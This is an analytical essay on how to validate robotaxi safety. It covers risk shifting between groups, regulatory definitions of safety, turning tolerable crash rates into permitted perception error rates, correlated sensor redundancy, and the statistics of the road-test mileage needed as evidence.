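Average safety can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers cause 10 serious crashes a year in each of two districts. Robotaxis then replace them and cause 4 in one district and 14 in the other. The total falls from 20 to 18, but the second district now has 40% more serious crashes.

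The same can happen to groups of road users. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which people might reject even though it saves 900 lives overall. They name children, road workers, wheelchair users and other people with limited mobility, and people with darker skin among the groups to whom risk could shift. A detector trained on too few examples of one of these groups could cause such a shift.

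The EU's approval process offers a partial answer, because manufacturers must show that their cars can handle specified scenarios as well as demonstrate the overall risk. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. A manufacturer can't excuse a failure in this scenario by pointing to car occupants it has saved in other situations. Ciuffo and colleagues add that assessing residual risk can help authorities find the scenarios with the highest risk.

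These requirements protect pedestrians in foreseeable situations, but they don't require manufacturers to compare one district or group with another. Manufacturers could set a separate criterion for each, but they would then need far more driving data because serious crashes within any one group are rare.

### New kinds of crash

Automated cars can reduce total harm and still cause crashes that a careful person would hardly ever cause. In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. They argue that the law judges individual acts, so a driver with a perfect 40-year record is still guilty after running a red light while drunk, and that a computer driver should not be treated more leniently.

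Koopman and Widen attribute the main counterargument to Kalra and Groves, which is that if automated cars already cause fewer deaths, holding them back until they make no strange mistakes means more people die in crashes involving human drivers. Koopman and Widen reply that some people will still object to a pattern of deaths that the manufacturer could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if the total is lower. In effect, they want ALARP in addition to a positive risk balance. This seems sensible, since fixing a known fault doesn't necessarily require keeping every car off the road.

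Ciuffo and colleagues say manufacturers may take into account that society is less tolerant of crashes involving automated vehicles, and the guidance suggests tightening the criteria over time.

A good average safety record may also be a poor guide to future risk. Every car in a fleet can run the same software, so the cars' mistakes are less independent than those of human drivers. A faulty update could cause many severe crashes before the company withdraws it, and a power cut that switches off traffic lights across a city could have a similar effect.

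### Which human drivers, on which roads

The quality of the data on human drivers limits any comparison with them. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that accident databases differ in their definitions, in which accidents they include and in how many they miss. Detailed data for a specific operational design domain may not exist.

These problems can make the test for robotaxis either too strict or too lenient. If people fail to report minor crashes while a robotaxi company reports all of its own, human drivers look safer than they are and the test is too strict. Comparing new robotaxis on quiet city streets in fine weather with all human driving makes the test too lenient, because the human figures include old cars, snow and dangerous country roads. In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest.

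Matching the human data to the roads, weather and vehicles of the automated service would reduce these errors but requires detailed records. Koopman and Widen suggest that a safety margin of tenfold or more could make the minor differences negligible, but a car would then have to be far safer than a positive risk balance requires.

### What "safe" means

Some disagreements about acceptable risk arise because "safe" can mean either that there is no risk (the absolute sense) or that the remaining risk is tolerable (the relative sense). *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines which sense European, British and UN rules use.

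The provisions of Germany's implementing regulation for automated vehicles differ on how much risk may remain. One requires the authorities to withdraw a permit if dangers to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Read literally, it would prohibit every automated car. A second tolerates the general risk typical of local traffic, and a third requires tests to show that automated vehicles are safer than human-driven ones. A car exactly as safe as human drivers could therefore pass the second provision but fail the other two.

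The UN and EU rules use the relative sense throughout, as does the British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which requires cars to meet an "acceptably safe standard". Nolte and colleagues consider the British act the most consistent of the texts they reviewed, although it doesn't define safety or risk either. They recommend that regulators issue clarifications to remove the contradictions.

Definitions of risk also differ in which kinds of harm they count. ISO 21448 counts only harm to people, while a more general ISO guide includes damage to property and the environment. Koopman and Widen propose a broader term, "loss", that also covers harm to animals and to society more widely. Nolte and colleagues agree that physical harm is too narrow, but see no need for a new term because existing definitions of risk can already include values such as mobility and obeying the law.

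The choice of risk criterion affects which perception errors a manufacturer has to limit. For example, a robotaxi might fail to recognise a fire engine and block its way. Under a criterion based on fatalities per hour, this error counts only if someone dies as a result and investigators trace the death to the robotaxi.

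## From a tolerable crash rate to a permitted perception error rate

A limit on deaths or crashes per hour applies to the whole car, but the engineers who build its detector need to know how many errors the detector may make. They can use the 2022 model by Oboril and colleagues to turn a tolerable crash rate into a permitted error rate, or a measured error rate into an expected crash rate.

### Errors and dangerous situations

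The model counts only severe errors, the safety-relevant ones that can cause a collision rated S2 or S3. Even these need the wrong traffic situation to cause a crash. Missing the vehicle ahead has no consequences, for example, if that vehicle is faster and pulling away. For one type of error, the formula is:

crash rate = rate of severe errors × probability of a dangerous situation

A situation is dangerous if a severe perception error during it would cause a crash. A car that makes one severe error per 1,000 hours and spends 20% of its time in dangerous situations would crash about once per 5,000 hours.

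Phantoms are dangerous when another vehicle follows closely, and missed vehicles are dangerous when the vehicle ahead is slow or braking. The model therefore calculates a product for each type of error and adds them up, and does the same for each speed range:

crash rate = Σ over speed ranges of p × (λ₁ × s₁ + λ₂ × s₂)

Here p is the share of driving time in a speed range, λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates of severe Type I and Type II errors, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of time in which each type would cause a crash. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar sum over traffic scenarios, with injury severity as a further factor.

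An annex to ISO 21448 describes a similar calculation that starts from the tolerated rate of harm. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the manufacturer divides this rate by three probabilities: that the circumstances are dangerous, that nobody can control the outcome, and that the injuries are severe enough to count. Suppose a manufacturer tolerates one severe rear-end crash per million hours from needless braking. If another car is close behind in 5% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 20% of those, and 10% of the collisions are severe, then one needless braking in 1,000 ends in a severe crash, so the car may brake needlessly at most once per 1,000 hours.

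### A motorway example

Oboril and colleagues applied their model to cars following other vehicles on German motorways at 80 to 180 km/h. They considered only missed vehicles, because a phantom vehicle would have to cause more than a second of emergency braking to do serious harm in this traffic. They took traffic situations from the highD drone recordings and treated a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the car behind was less than five seconds from hitting it.

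| Speed range | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

If the detector misses vehicles equally often at every speed, about one severe miss in five leads to a crash. The slowest speed range accounts for 23% of the driving time but 36% of the crashes.

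For the tolerable crash rate, Oboril and colleagues started from human drivers. German statistics for 2019 show 19,980 motorway accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion km. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one per 130,000 hours, which they round to one per 100,000. The permitted rate of severe misses is then:

10⁻⁵ per hour / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is one severe miss per 20,000 hours. A car ten times as safe could make only one per 200,000 hours.

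The paper's text gives the weighted probability as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone, while its table of permitted rates uses 0.199. This slip has little effect, since 0.176 would permit 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour. The same passage also says, more loosely, that misses must be rarer than 10⁻⁴ to match human drivers. This matters more, because 10⁻⁴ is twice the limit in the table.

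Even the stricter limit allots the whole tolerable crash rate to missed vehicles, leaving nothing for phantom detections, planning mistakes or hardware failures. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) suggest reserving between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk for perception, though they call for more research on the right share. At one tenth, just matching human drivers would limit a car to one severe miss per 200,000 hours.

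### Seventeen frames or three misses

To show the calculation in the other direction, Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, an academic lidar detector, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset. They assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary and that the car was driving at the speed limit. The detector made three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total.

| What counts as one error | Errors per hour | Expected time between crashes |
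|---|---|---|
| Each frame with a miss | 12.1 | 0.4 hours |
| Each continuous miss | 2.1 | 2.3 hours |

The paper uses the first method and gives the result as 12.1 errors per *second*, but 17 frames in 1.4 hours is 12.1 per hour. Neither crash rate describes a real robotaxi. The 2022 demonstration combines a single-sensor detector that found about 90% of objects with traffic data from different roads. Three misses are also too few to give a reliable rate.

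The demonstration is more useful for showing how much the choice of unit affects the result. The same recording gives crash rates that differ by a factor of almost six, depending only on what counts as one error. Counting frames also makes the result depend on the frame rate. Lyft's recordings have five frames per second, but at 20 frames per second the same three misses would fill about 68 frames. The formula would then predict a crash every six minutes, although the detector had missed the same vehicles for the same length of time.

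Counting continuous misses avoids this problem but treats a miss of a fifth of a second the same as one of 16 seconds. The longer miss leaves less time to brake and gives a dangerous situation more time to develop. Suppose a dangerous situation begins every three minutes and lasts 36 seconds, so that it fills 20% of the time. A very brief miss has a 20% chance of coinciding with one, but an 18-second miss has a 30% chance. Multiplying by the share of dangerous time therefore underestimates the risk from long misses.

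Simulations confirm that duration matters. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) made the vehicle ahead disappear at random from the object list of the driving software Apollo. They varied how often the vehicle appeared in the list and how long each gap lasted, and found that the length of the gaps affected collisions more. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway traffic in which the vehicle ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

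A better unit would be a miss that lasts too long for the car to recover. *The missing link* (2021) likewise defines hazardous misperceptions as sequences of frames. To estimate what share of these sequences end in a crash, engineers could insert random misses into randomly chosen simulated drives and count the collisions. Or they could assume that every sequence ends in a crash, which is safe but makes the permitted error rate stricter than necessary.

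*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The method uses a different unit, the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle well enough, and models it for each sensor. In this model, a late detection raises the impact speed instead of counting as a total failure.

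In the worked example, which uses numbers chosen for clarity rather than realism, a vehicle partly blocks the lane. In 100,000 simulated encounters, the probability of an injury above the lowest of the three levels is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. With 0.02 encounters per hour, the rate of such injuries is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly ten times the risk budget, so the design needs further safety measures.

### From a missed object to a missed image

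Developers often measure a detector image by image, so they may also need a permitted miss rate per image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives one for an aircraft system that warns taxiing pilots about "No Entry" signs. In the safety analysis, the permitted probability of missing a sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴. The system confirms a sign only if the detector finds it in a set number of the 12 images available.

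If detecting the sign in six of the 12 images is enough and misses in successive images are independent, the detector could miss the sign in about 12% of the images and still meet the target. But successive images of the same sign are very similar. If dirt on the sign made the detector fail in all 12 images or in none, the permitted miss rate per image would be only 0.02%. The same applies to a car's camera, whose successive frames usually show the same vehicle in the same light.

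### What independent sensors would allow

One severe miss per 20,000 hours is a demanding limit for a single detector. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) proposes two separate channels, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car by itself. If each channel has a dangerous failure once per 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Weast concludes that the car would fail once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate each channel's rate in a few months, but no fleet could realistically demonstrate the combined rate directly.

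The hour is an arbitrary unit here too, because two failures in the same hour are harmless if they don't overlap. If each failure lasted one second, independent channels would fail simultaneously about once in 180 billion hours. Weast's figure is cautious in this respect, but it holds only if the channels fail independently.

Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for two channels that are not independent. If each fails with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then:

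probability that both fail ≈ ρ × p + p²

A correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means the channels always fail together. The next table applies the formula to the motorway limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, treating each hour as one trial, as in Weast's calculation.

| Correlation | Permitted failures of each channel |
|---|---|
| 0 | One per 140 hours |
| 0.01 | One per 270 hours |
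| 0.1 | One per 2,000 hours |
| 0.6 | One per 12,000 hours |
| 1 | One per 20,000 hours |

If the channels are independent, each can have an error rate about 140 times as high as a single detector could. At a correlation of 0.6, most of this advantage is gone. The stricter the target, the more a weak correlation matters. At a correlation of 0.01, Weast's two channels would fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as if they were independent.

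Voting systems have the same weakness. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times, respectively. Adding a small allowance for the limited data gives estimated miss probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the pedestrian in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Confirming that figure by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many as the sensor tests used.

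Now suppose that one encounter in 1,000 happens in conditions that blind two of the sensors. The car then fails to brake in at least one encounter in 1,000, about 90 times as often as calculated. The 1,000 tests could easily have included no such encounter.

### Why sensors fail together

Fog causes errors in both cameras and lidar. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* nevertheless argues that the two sensors' errors are roughly independent, because in bad weather a camera may miss objects while a lidar reports phantom objects caused by reflections from particles in the air. This supports independence for misses only if the lidar still detects the real vehicle behind the fog. If it doesn't, both sensors miss the vehicle and the lidar also reports a phantom.

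Radar and lidar use different physical principles but can still share a weakness. Werling and colleagues report that the software for both sensors sometimes has difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background, which makes it more likely that both miss the same stopped vehicle.

An average can hide this. For example, suppose stationary vehicles make up 1% of encounters, and two channels each miss 1% of stationary vehicles but only 0.01% of moving ones. Each channel then misses about 0.02% of vehicles overall. Multiplying the two averages gives about one joint miss in 25 million encounters. If the channels are independent within each group, the correct rate is about one in a million, 25 times as high, and nearly all the joint misses involve stationary vehicles. Werling and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating each sensor's performance separately for each scenario.

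Training can also create shared weaknesses. If two detectors learn from the same recordings that contain no overturned lorries, both may fail to detect the first one they encounter. Shared labels are a risk even when the sensors differ. If the annotators did not mark a type of object, both detectors may learn to ignore it, and a test that uses the same labels would not count the misses.

BMW trained its radar, lidar and camera channels on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. Gottschalk and colleagues tested how much separate training data helps, using simple networks that classified handwritten letters and small photographs. It lowered the correlations between the networks' errors from 0.71–0.74 to 0.57–0.66. Changing the networks' architecture or starting weights made hardly any difference. When the networks received different views of three-dimensional digits, as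 a rough imitation of different sensors, the correlations fell further, but not enough for the networks to count as independent.

These are toy tasks, and the correlations may be much lower between a real camera and a real radar. The results still show that separate training data do not guarantee independence, probably because some images are hard for any network.

Some shared causes arise outside the detectors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor appears to be working normally, and that software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines them. Sensors may also duplicate only part of each other's work. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by which capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number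 of sensors. For instance, a radar can confirm that a vehicle is ahead but can't read the colour of a traffic light.

The official guidance accepts the multiplication only under certain conditions. Ciuffo and colleagues allow manufacturers to split a risk criterion into parts and validate each separately if the system's architecture shows "a certain degree of statistical independence" and a failure happens only when all the individual weaknesses occur at the same time. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar rule in ISO's annex on redundancy, which requires manufacturers to first analyse whether the channels are independent.

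Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that testing to show a low enough correlation between sensor errors takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Manufacturers therefore have to rely partly on engineering arguments for independence, such as the sensors' different physical principles, and on targeted tests in fog, with stationary vehicles and in other conditions that could make several sensors fail at once.

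### When errors and danger coincide

The crash-rate model also assumes that errors are independent of the traffic situation. This is doubtful, because the conditions that make driving dangerous often make perception harder. Dense traffic hides vehicles behind one another and leads to more sudden braking. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021) modelled the misses of roof-mounted lidars as depending on occlusion, weather, light and reflections, and found that the lidars performed better close to the car. Werling and colleagues note that rain reduces both the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and the grip available for braking.

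In the motorway example, this assumption can understate the crash rate by at most a factor of five, because the model already assumes that one miss in five leads to a crash. The crash rate would reach that maximum if all severe misses happened in dangerous situations. If severe misses were three times as frequent in dangerous situations as elsewhere, the crash rate would be about twice the calculated one. The error can be much larger for rare dangers. If a situation fills only 0.1% of driving time and all the relevant misses happen in it, the model understates the crash rate by a factor of 1,000.

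Separate terms for rain, darkness or stationary traffic could solve this, though more speed ranges would not. But each additional term needs its own data. Oboril and colleagues recommend a coarser model when data are scarce, which brings back the averages that hide dangerous combinations. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that the relevant failures mostly occur in unusual conditions, and that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions.

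### Human traffic data for an automated car

The 0.199 in the motorway example describes how often human drivers get into dangerous situations. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that an automated car may drive quite differently. If it kept longer gaps and spent half as much time in dangerous situations, it could make twice as many severe misses for the same crash rate. If it drove hesitantly and other drivers often cut in ahead of it, the permitted rate of severe misses would fall.

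Data from human driving may not apply to an automated car, even one that simply drives more slowly. Suppose the car never exceeds 100 km/h on the motorway. According to the table, it would be in a dangerous situation 30.8% of the time, and the permitted rate would tighten to one severe miss per 31,000 hours. But people may drive at that speed because traffic is heavy, whereas the automated car would also do so on an empty road, so the 30.8% could be much too high for it.

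The highD recordings were too few to represent even human driving on German motorways. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each recording they added.

A manufacturer can replace the human figures with data from its own test cars, but this data also goes out of date. If a software update makes the car follow other vehicles more closely, the car spends more time in dangerous situations, so the permitted error rate falls even if the detector has not changed.

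## How much driving is needed as evidence

A manufacturer that tolerates one death per 10 million hours has to show that its car meets this limit. ISO 21448 calls the tolerated risk the acceptance criterion. It defines a validation target as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", such as a set number of test hours without hazardous behaviour. The target depends on the test method, the market and the driving situations, so the same criterion may need several targets, for instance one for road tests and another for simulations.

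Driving 10 million hours without a death is weak evidence that a car causes at most one death per 10 million hours on average. A car that averages exactly one would pass this test 37% of the time, and a slightly worse car would pass almost as often.

### The zero-event rule

ISO's method assumes that the events follow a Poisson distribution, which applies when they happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per hour, the probability of exactly k events in T hours is:

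P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

For k = 0, this is e^(−λT). The longer the test, the less likely an unsafe car is to get through it by luck. To reach a confidence level C, the manufacturer has to keep that chance at or below 1 − C for a car exactly at the tolerated rate. Solving e^(−λT) ≤ 1 − C for T gives the required test time:

T ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the car has to drive about 30 million hours without a death (−ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by 10⁻⁷). A fleet of 1,000 cars would need 3.4 years of nonstop driving, or 8.2 years at ten hours a day.

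The car fails this test if a single death occurs, even if it is safer than the limit requires. To make such an unlucky failure less likely, the manufacturer can decide in advance to run a longer test that allows one or two deaths.

| Deaths allowed | Hours needed | Chance of passing for a car at half the tolerated rate | Chance of passing for a car at a tenth of the tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
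| 0 | 30 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63 million | 39% | 97% |

A car twice as safe as required would fail all three tests more often than not. To be fairly sure of passing, a manufacturer needs a car far safer than its own criterion requires. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the test only limits how often an unacceptable car passes. A pass therefore doesn't mean that the car is safe with 95% probability.

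The standard sets no confidence level. According to the 2019 version (ISO, 2019), the driving time required at 63% confidence is one divided by the tolerated rate, which here means 10 million hours. At 99%, it is 4.6 times as long. Betschinske and colleagues give the standard's level as 67%, but their factor of 4.6 fits 63%. They warn that others may see lowering the confidence level without justification as negligence.

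The Poisson assumption is also doubtful for a fleet running the same software, because the vehicles' crashes may not be independent. The formula applies only if the test drives resemble later use, so thirty million hours in a desert city would be poor evidence of safety in snow.

### The emergency braking example

ISO's worked example is an automatic emergency braking system. In the 2019 version, its radar can mistake a manhole cover or a drinks can for an obstacle. The hazardous behaviour is unnecessary braking, and the main danger is a rear-end collision. The developers first limit how hard or how long the system may brake. They then eliminate every known cause of unnecessary braking except a moving drinks can, which they accept because they consider it very rare. The long road test is for causes that have not been identified.

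According to Betschinske and colleagues, the example in Annex C of the 2022 edition requires false braking to be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The manufacturer divides the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, using a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions to make the requirement stricter. A factor below 1 then allows for collisions that followed justified braking, and another factor of at least 1 adds a safety margin.

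The published formulas don't specify numbers, but American data give an idea of the scale. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* puts police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019 at nearly 2.2 million. The next table assumes that vehicles travelled 5.2 trillion km that year and that half of the crashes followed justified braking. It uses a safety factor of 2.

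| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between human rear-end crashes | 5.2 trillion km / 2.2 million | 2.4 million km |
| Without crashes after justified braking | Divide by 0.5 | 4.7 million km |
| With the safety factor | Multiply by 2 | 9.5 million km |
| Test distance at 63% confidence | Multiply by 1 | 9.5 million km |
| Test distance at 95% confidence | Multiply by 3 | 28 million km |

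To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit on false braking, testers must drive 28 million km without any false braking. A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving 100,000 km a year, would need almost three years to cover that distance.

The comparison is strict because it compares false brakings with collisions, although most false brakings end without one. Putze and colleagues point out that ISO defines acceptance criteria in terms of harm but also applies the term to hazardous behaviour, as it does here. The comparison is also lenient, because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision that people cause. A system that just met the limit might therefore cause more collisions than it prevented if most of its false brakings led to collisions. Betschinske and colleagues suggest adding a factor to correct for this.

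The 2019 example uses simulation to address the first problem. One car follows another at the same speed, with randomly chosen gaps and reaction times, and the front car brakes without cause. The simulation gives the share of false brakings that end in a collision at each speed, and the manufacturer multiplies the test distance by this share. If one false braking in ten ended in a collision, the distance would fall from 28 million km to 2.8 million km. Only unneeded braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds counts as hazardous. ISO also suggests a mix of conditions for the test drives, such as 35% at night and 5% in fog, although its weather shares add up to only 97%.

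If the car brakes for a phantom obstacle after 20 million km, the test has failed. The engineers may have to modify the system, depending on how serious the event was, and they must begin a new test. They can't extend the old one, because that would give a bad system a second chance. In the fatality example, a manufacturer might plan for 30 million hours without a death and, after one death, switch to the 47-million-hour test, which allows one. A car with exactly the tolerated fatality rate would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

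ISO also warns that an early failure may leave more driving to do than a fresh start would require. In the fatality figures, a death in the first hour leaves almost 47 million hours to go, compared with 30 million for a new car. Resetting the count to zero is justified only if the engineers have removed the cause of the failure.

### 275 million miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that demonstrating safety through road tests is impractical. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this argument well known. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated car would have to cover 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the car is ten times as safe as human drivers would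 require ten times the distance.

Fleets have grown since then. If the 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's November 2026 recall each drove 100 miles a day, together they would reach 275 million miles in about 20 months. But the original argument still holds for the decision to release the vehicles, because a fleet of this size is already carrying passengers and its mileage comes too late to justify that decision.

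A company can get an answer sooner by counting less serious crashes. Ciuffo and colleagues list injuries, collisions and the energy of impact as possible measures. Measuring the rate of a type of crash that is 100 times as common as fatal ones takes a hundredth of the driving, or 300,000 hours instead of 30 million. But the rate of minor crashes may not predict the rate of deaths. A car that rarely bumps into anything in slow traffic but fails to detect pedestrians on dark main roads could have a low collision rate but a high fatality rate.

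There is no general agreement on how much road testing is enough. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 under which about as much test driving is appropriate for level 3 systems as for current level 2 systems. For rare, severe crashes, that is far less driving than the zero-event rule would require, so most of the evidence would have to come from other sources.

### Ten ways to drive less

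Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt looked for such evidence in a project funded by the supplier Continental. They compared ten ways to reduce road testing and judged each on four criteria: whether engineers can calculate the saving, how far the method threatens the validity of the result, what is still missing before anyone can apply it, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internal design.

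| Method | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the limit on harm into a limit on hazardous behaviour | Most false brakings harm nobody, so more are tolerable | The probabilities may depend on each other and on the car |
| Split the hazardous behaviour into a trigger and a response | Triggers are frequent and quick to measure | Data from older systems may not fit the new one |
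| Use independent channels | Each channel needs a less demanding test | Channels can fail together |
| Lower the confidence level or safety factor | The test is shorter | The result is less certain |
| Test sequentially | Engineers can evaluate results as they arrive | The shortest possible test is rarely shorter |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Earlier knowledge counts | Nobody has a standard way to put a number on it |
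| Choose demanding routes | Failures are more frequent | The results need correcting for the unusual routes |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses are more common than crashes | The result depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Replay old recordings | New software needs no new drives | New sensors produce different data |
| Test selected scenarios | Uneventful driving drops out | Nobody has set a threshold for sufficient coverage |

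They found that every method had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road tests. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. Apart from a few calculations of test distance, they found hardly any detailed worked examples in the literature, so the methods may look better or worse once manufacturers publish real applications.

Some of the savings are smaller than they look, including those from splitting the test into trigger and response. If the limit is one false braking per 10 million km, the direct test would take 30 million km. Suppose the system wrongly predicts a collision about once per 1,000 km, but its decision logic should stop all but one in 10,000 of these predictions from causing braking. Engineers can measure the rate of wrong predictions quickly. If they establish each part with 97.5% confidence, they can have at least 95%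 confidence in the combined result.

Showing that at most one wrong prediction in 10,000 leads to braking requires observing about 37,000 wrong predictions, none of which leads to braking. If the system makes one wrong prediction per 1,000 km, this takes 37 million km of driving, more than the direct test. The method saves driving only if the wrong predictions come from another source, such as recordings made with older cars. The engineers then have to show that the new system makes the same kinds of wrong prediction on those recordings as on its own recordings.

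At 99% confidence, sequential testing can have a shorter minimum distance than the zero-event test only if the manufacturer accepts a risk of more than 92% of rejecting a good system. Its main advantage is that engineers can continue testing after a failure without invalidating the statistics.

Testing on demanding routes would require a correction called importance sampling. If tunnels make up 1% of normal driving but half of the test, each false braking in a tunnel counts as 0.02 of an event. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had applied this correction to road tests, because a route differs from normal driving in so many respects at once. Testers can safely leave out roads where the system is always switched off without making this correction.

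### Simulation with weighted scenarios

Ciuffo and colleagues accept simulation as evidence for EU approval if manufacturers weight each scenario by how often it occurs. Suppose another car cuts in once an hour, and the simulated car crashes in one of 100 million such cases. A lorry standing in low sun occurs only once per 10,000 hours, but the simulated car hits it in one of 1,000 cases.

| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per hour |
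|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Lorry in low sun | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |

The lorry accounts for ten times as many crashes as the cut-ins. If such lorries were ten times as common as estimated, the true total crash rate would be about nine times the estimate. Further simulation would not reveal the mistake, because it only makes the crash probability for each scenario more precise. Data on how often each scenario occurs have to come from real traffic.

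The method also assumes that the simulated sensors fail as real ones do. If the camera model leaves out glare, the simulated car will brake for the lorry every time. A scenario that nobody thought of effectively has a weight of zero. Engineers can also test only some distances and speeds. Betschinske and colleagues note that behaviour doesn't always change smoothly between the tested values, so a car that handles a cut-in at 10 m and at 12 m could still fail at 11 m.

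### Replay of recorded drives

In replay, engineers run new software on recordings from earlier test drives. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a version that uses whole trips to estimate how many collisions the new software would have had and how severe they would have been. It also identifies events in which the car came close to failing, which engineers then vary in simulation. Whole trips have an advantage over selected scenarios because they contain ordinary traffic in its natural proportions, including situations nobody would have thought to simulate.

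Replaying recorded drives through new software works particularly well for testing false braking. If the software orders an emergency stop where the recorded car drove on, engineers can look at the scene and decide whether there was a reason to brake. All the data up to the braking command is real. Replay is less reliable for a system that does all the driving. Once the new software steers differently from the recorded car, the camera images no longer show the view from the car's new position, and the other drivers in the recording don't react to its movements. From then on, the replay is a simulation and needs the same assumptions about sensors and behaviour as any other.

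The hardware also has to match. A camera with a different resolution or mounting position gives the detector different images, and even the vibration of another car model can affect the measurements. In 2021, a company announced that it could convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details or validation of the method.

### Near misses and earlier evidence

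Extreme value analysis estimates how often crashes happen from near misses, which are much more common. Engineers measure how close the car came to a collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the most extreme values and extend it to the point of contact. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues tried this on data from ordinary driving. The method needed much less driving than a zero-event test, and its results agreed with accident statistics but depended heavily on which measure of closeness they chose.

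The method assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same pattern as near misses. This is plausible for a driver who follows too closely, since a few metres less would turn many near misses into crashes, but it is less plausible for perception errors. A car could keep generous distances from everything it detects and then hit an overturned lorry it failed to detect, without braking. There is a second problem if engineers calculate distances from the car's own object list, because a missed pedestrian never appears as a near miss. Measuring distances with an independent sensor would avoid that second problem.

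Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to include earlier evidence. They start with a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible they consider each possible event rate before the test, and update it with the results. If they consider every rate equally plausible at first, they need the same 30 million hours as before. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, is also meant to express a lack of knowledge, but it reduces the requirement to about 19 million hours. Because this reduction comes only from the choice of prior, and not from the car or the test, Betschinske and colleagues recommend the first prior unless the manufacturer can justify another.

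A justified prior could greatly reduce the driving needed. If a previous model drove 12 million hours without a death and the new car is at least as safe, the manufacturer could count those hours and drive only 18 million more. But the test is supposed to establish whether the new car is at least as safe. One compromise is to count the old hours at half their value, which would leave 24 million to drive, but there is no standard method for choosing the discount.

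### When earlier kilometres still count

Software updates make all these figures harder to reach. If a company updates its cars every month and has to restart the count each time, it would need about 41,000 cars driving nonstop to collect 30 million hours before the next update. If earlier driving always still counts after an update, a company could release a dangerous version based on an older version's record. An update led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses despite the distance they had already driven.

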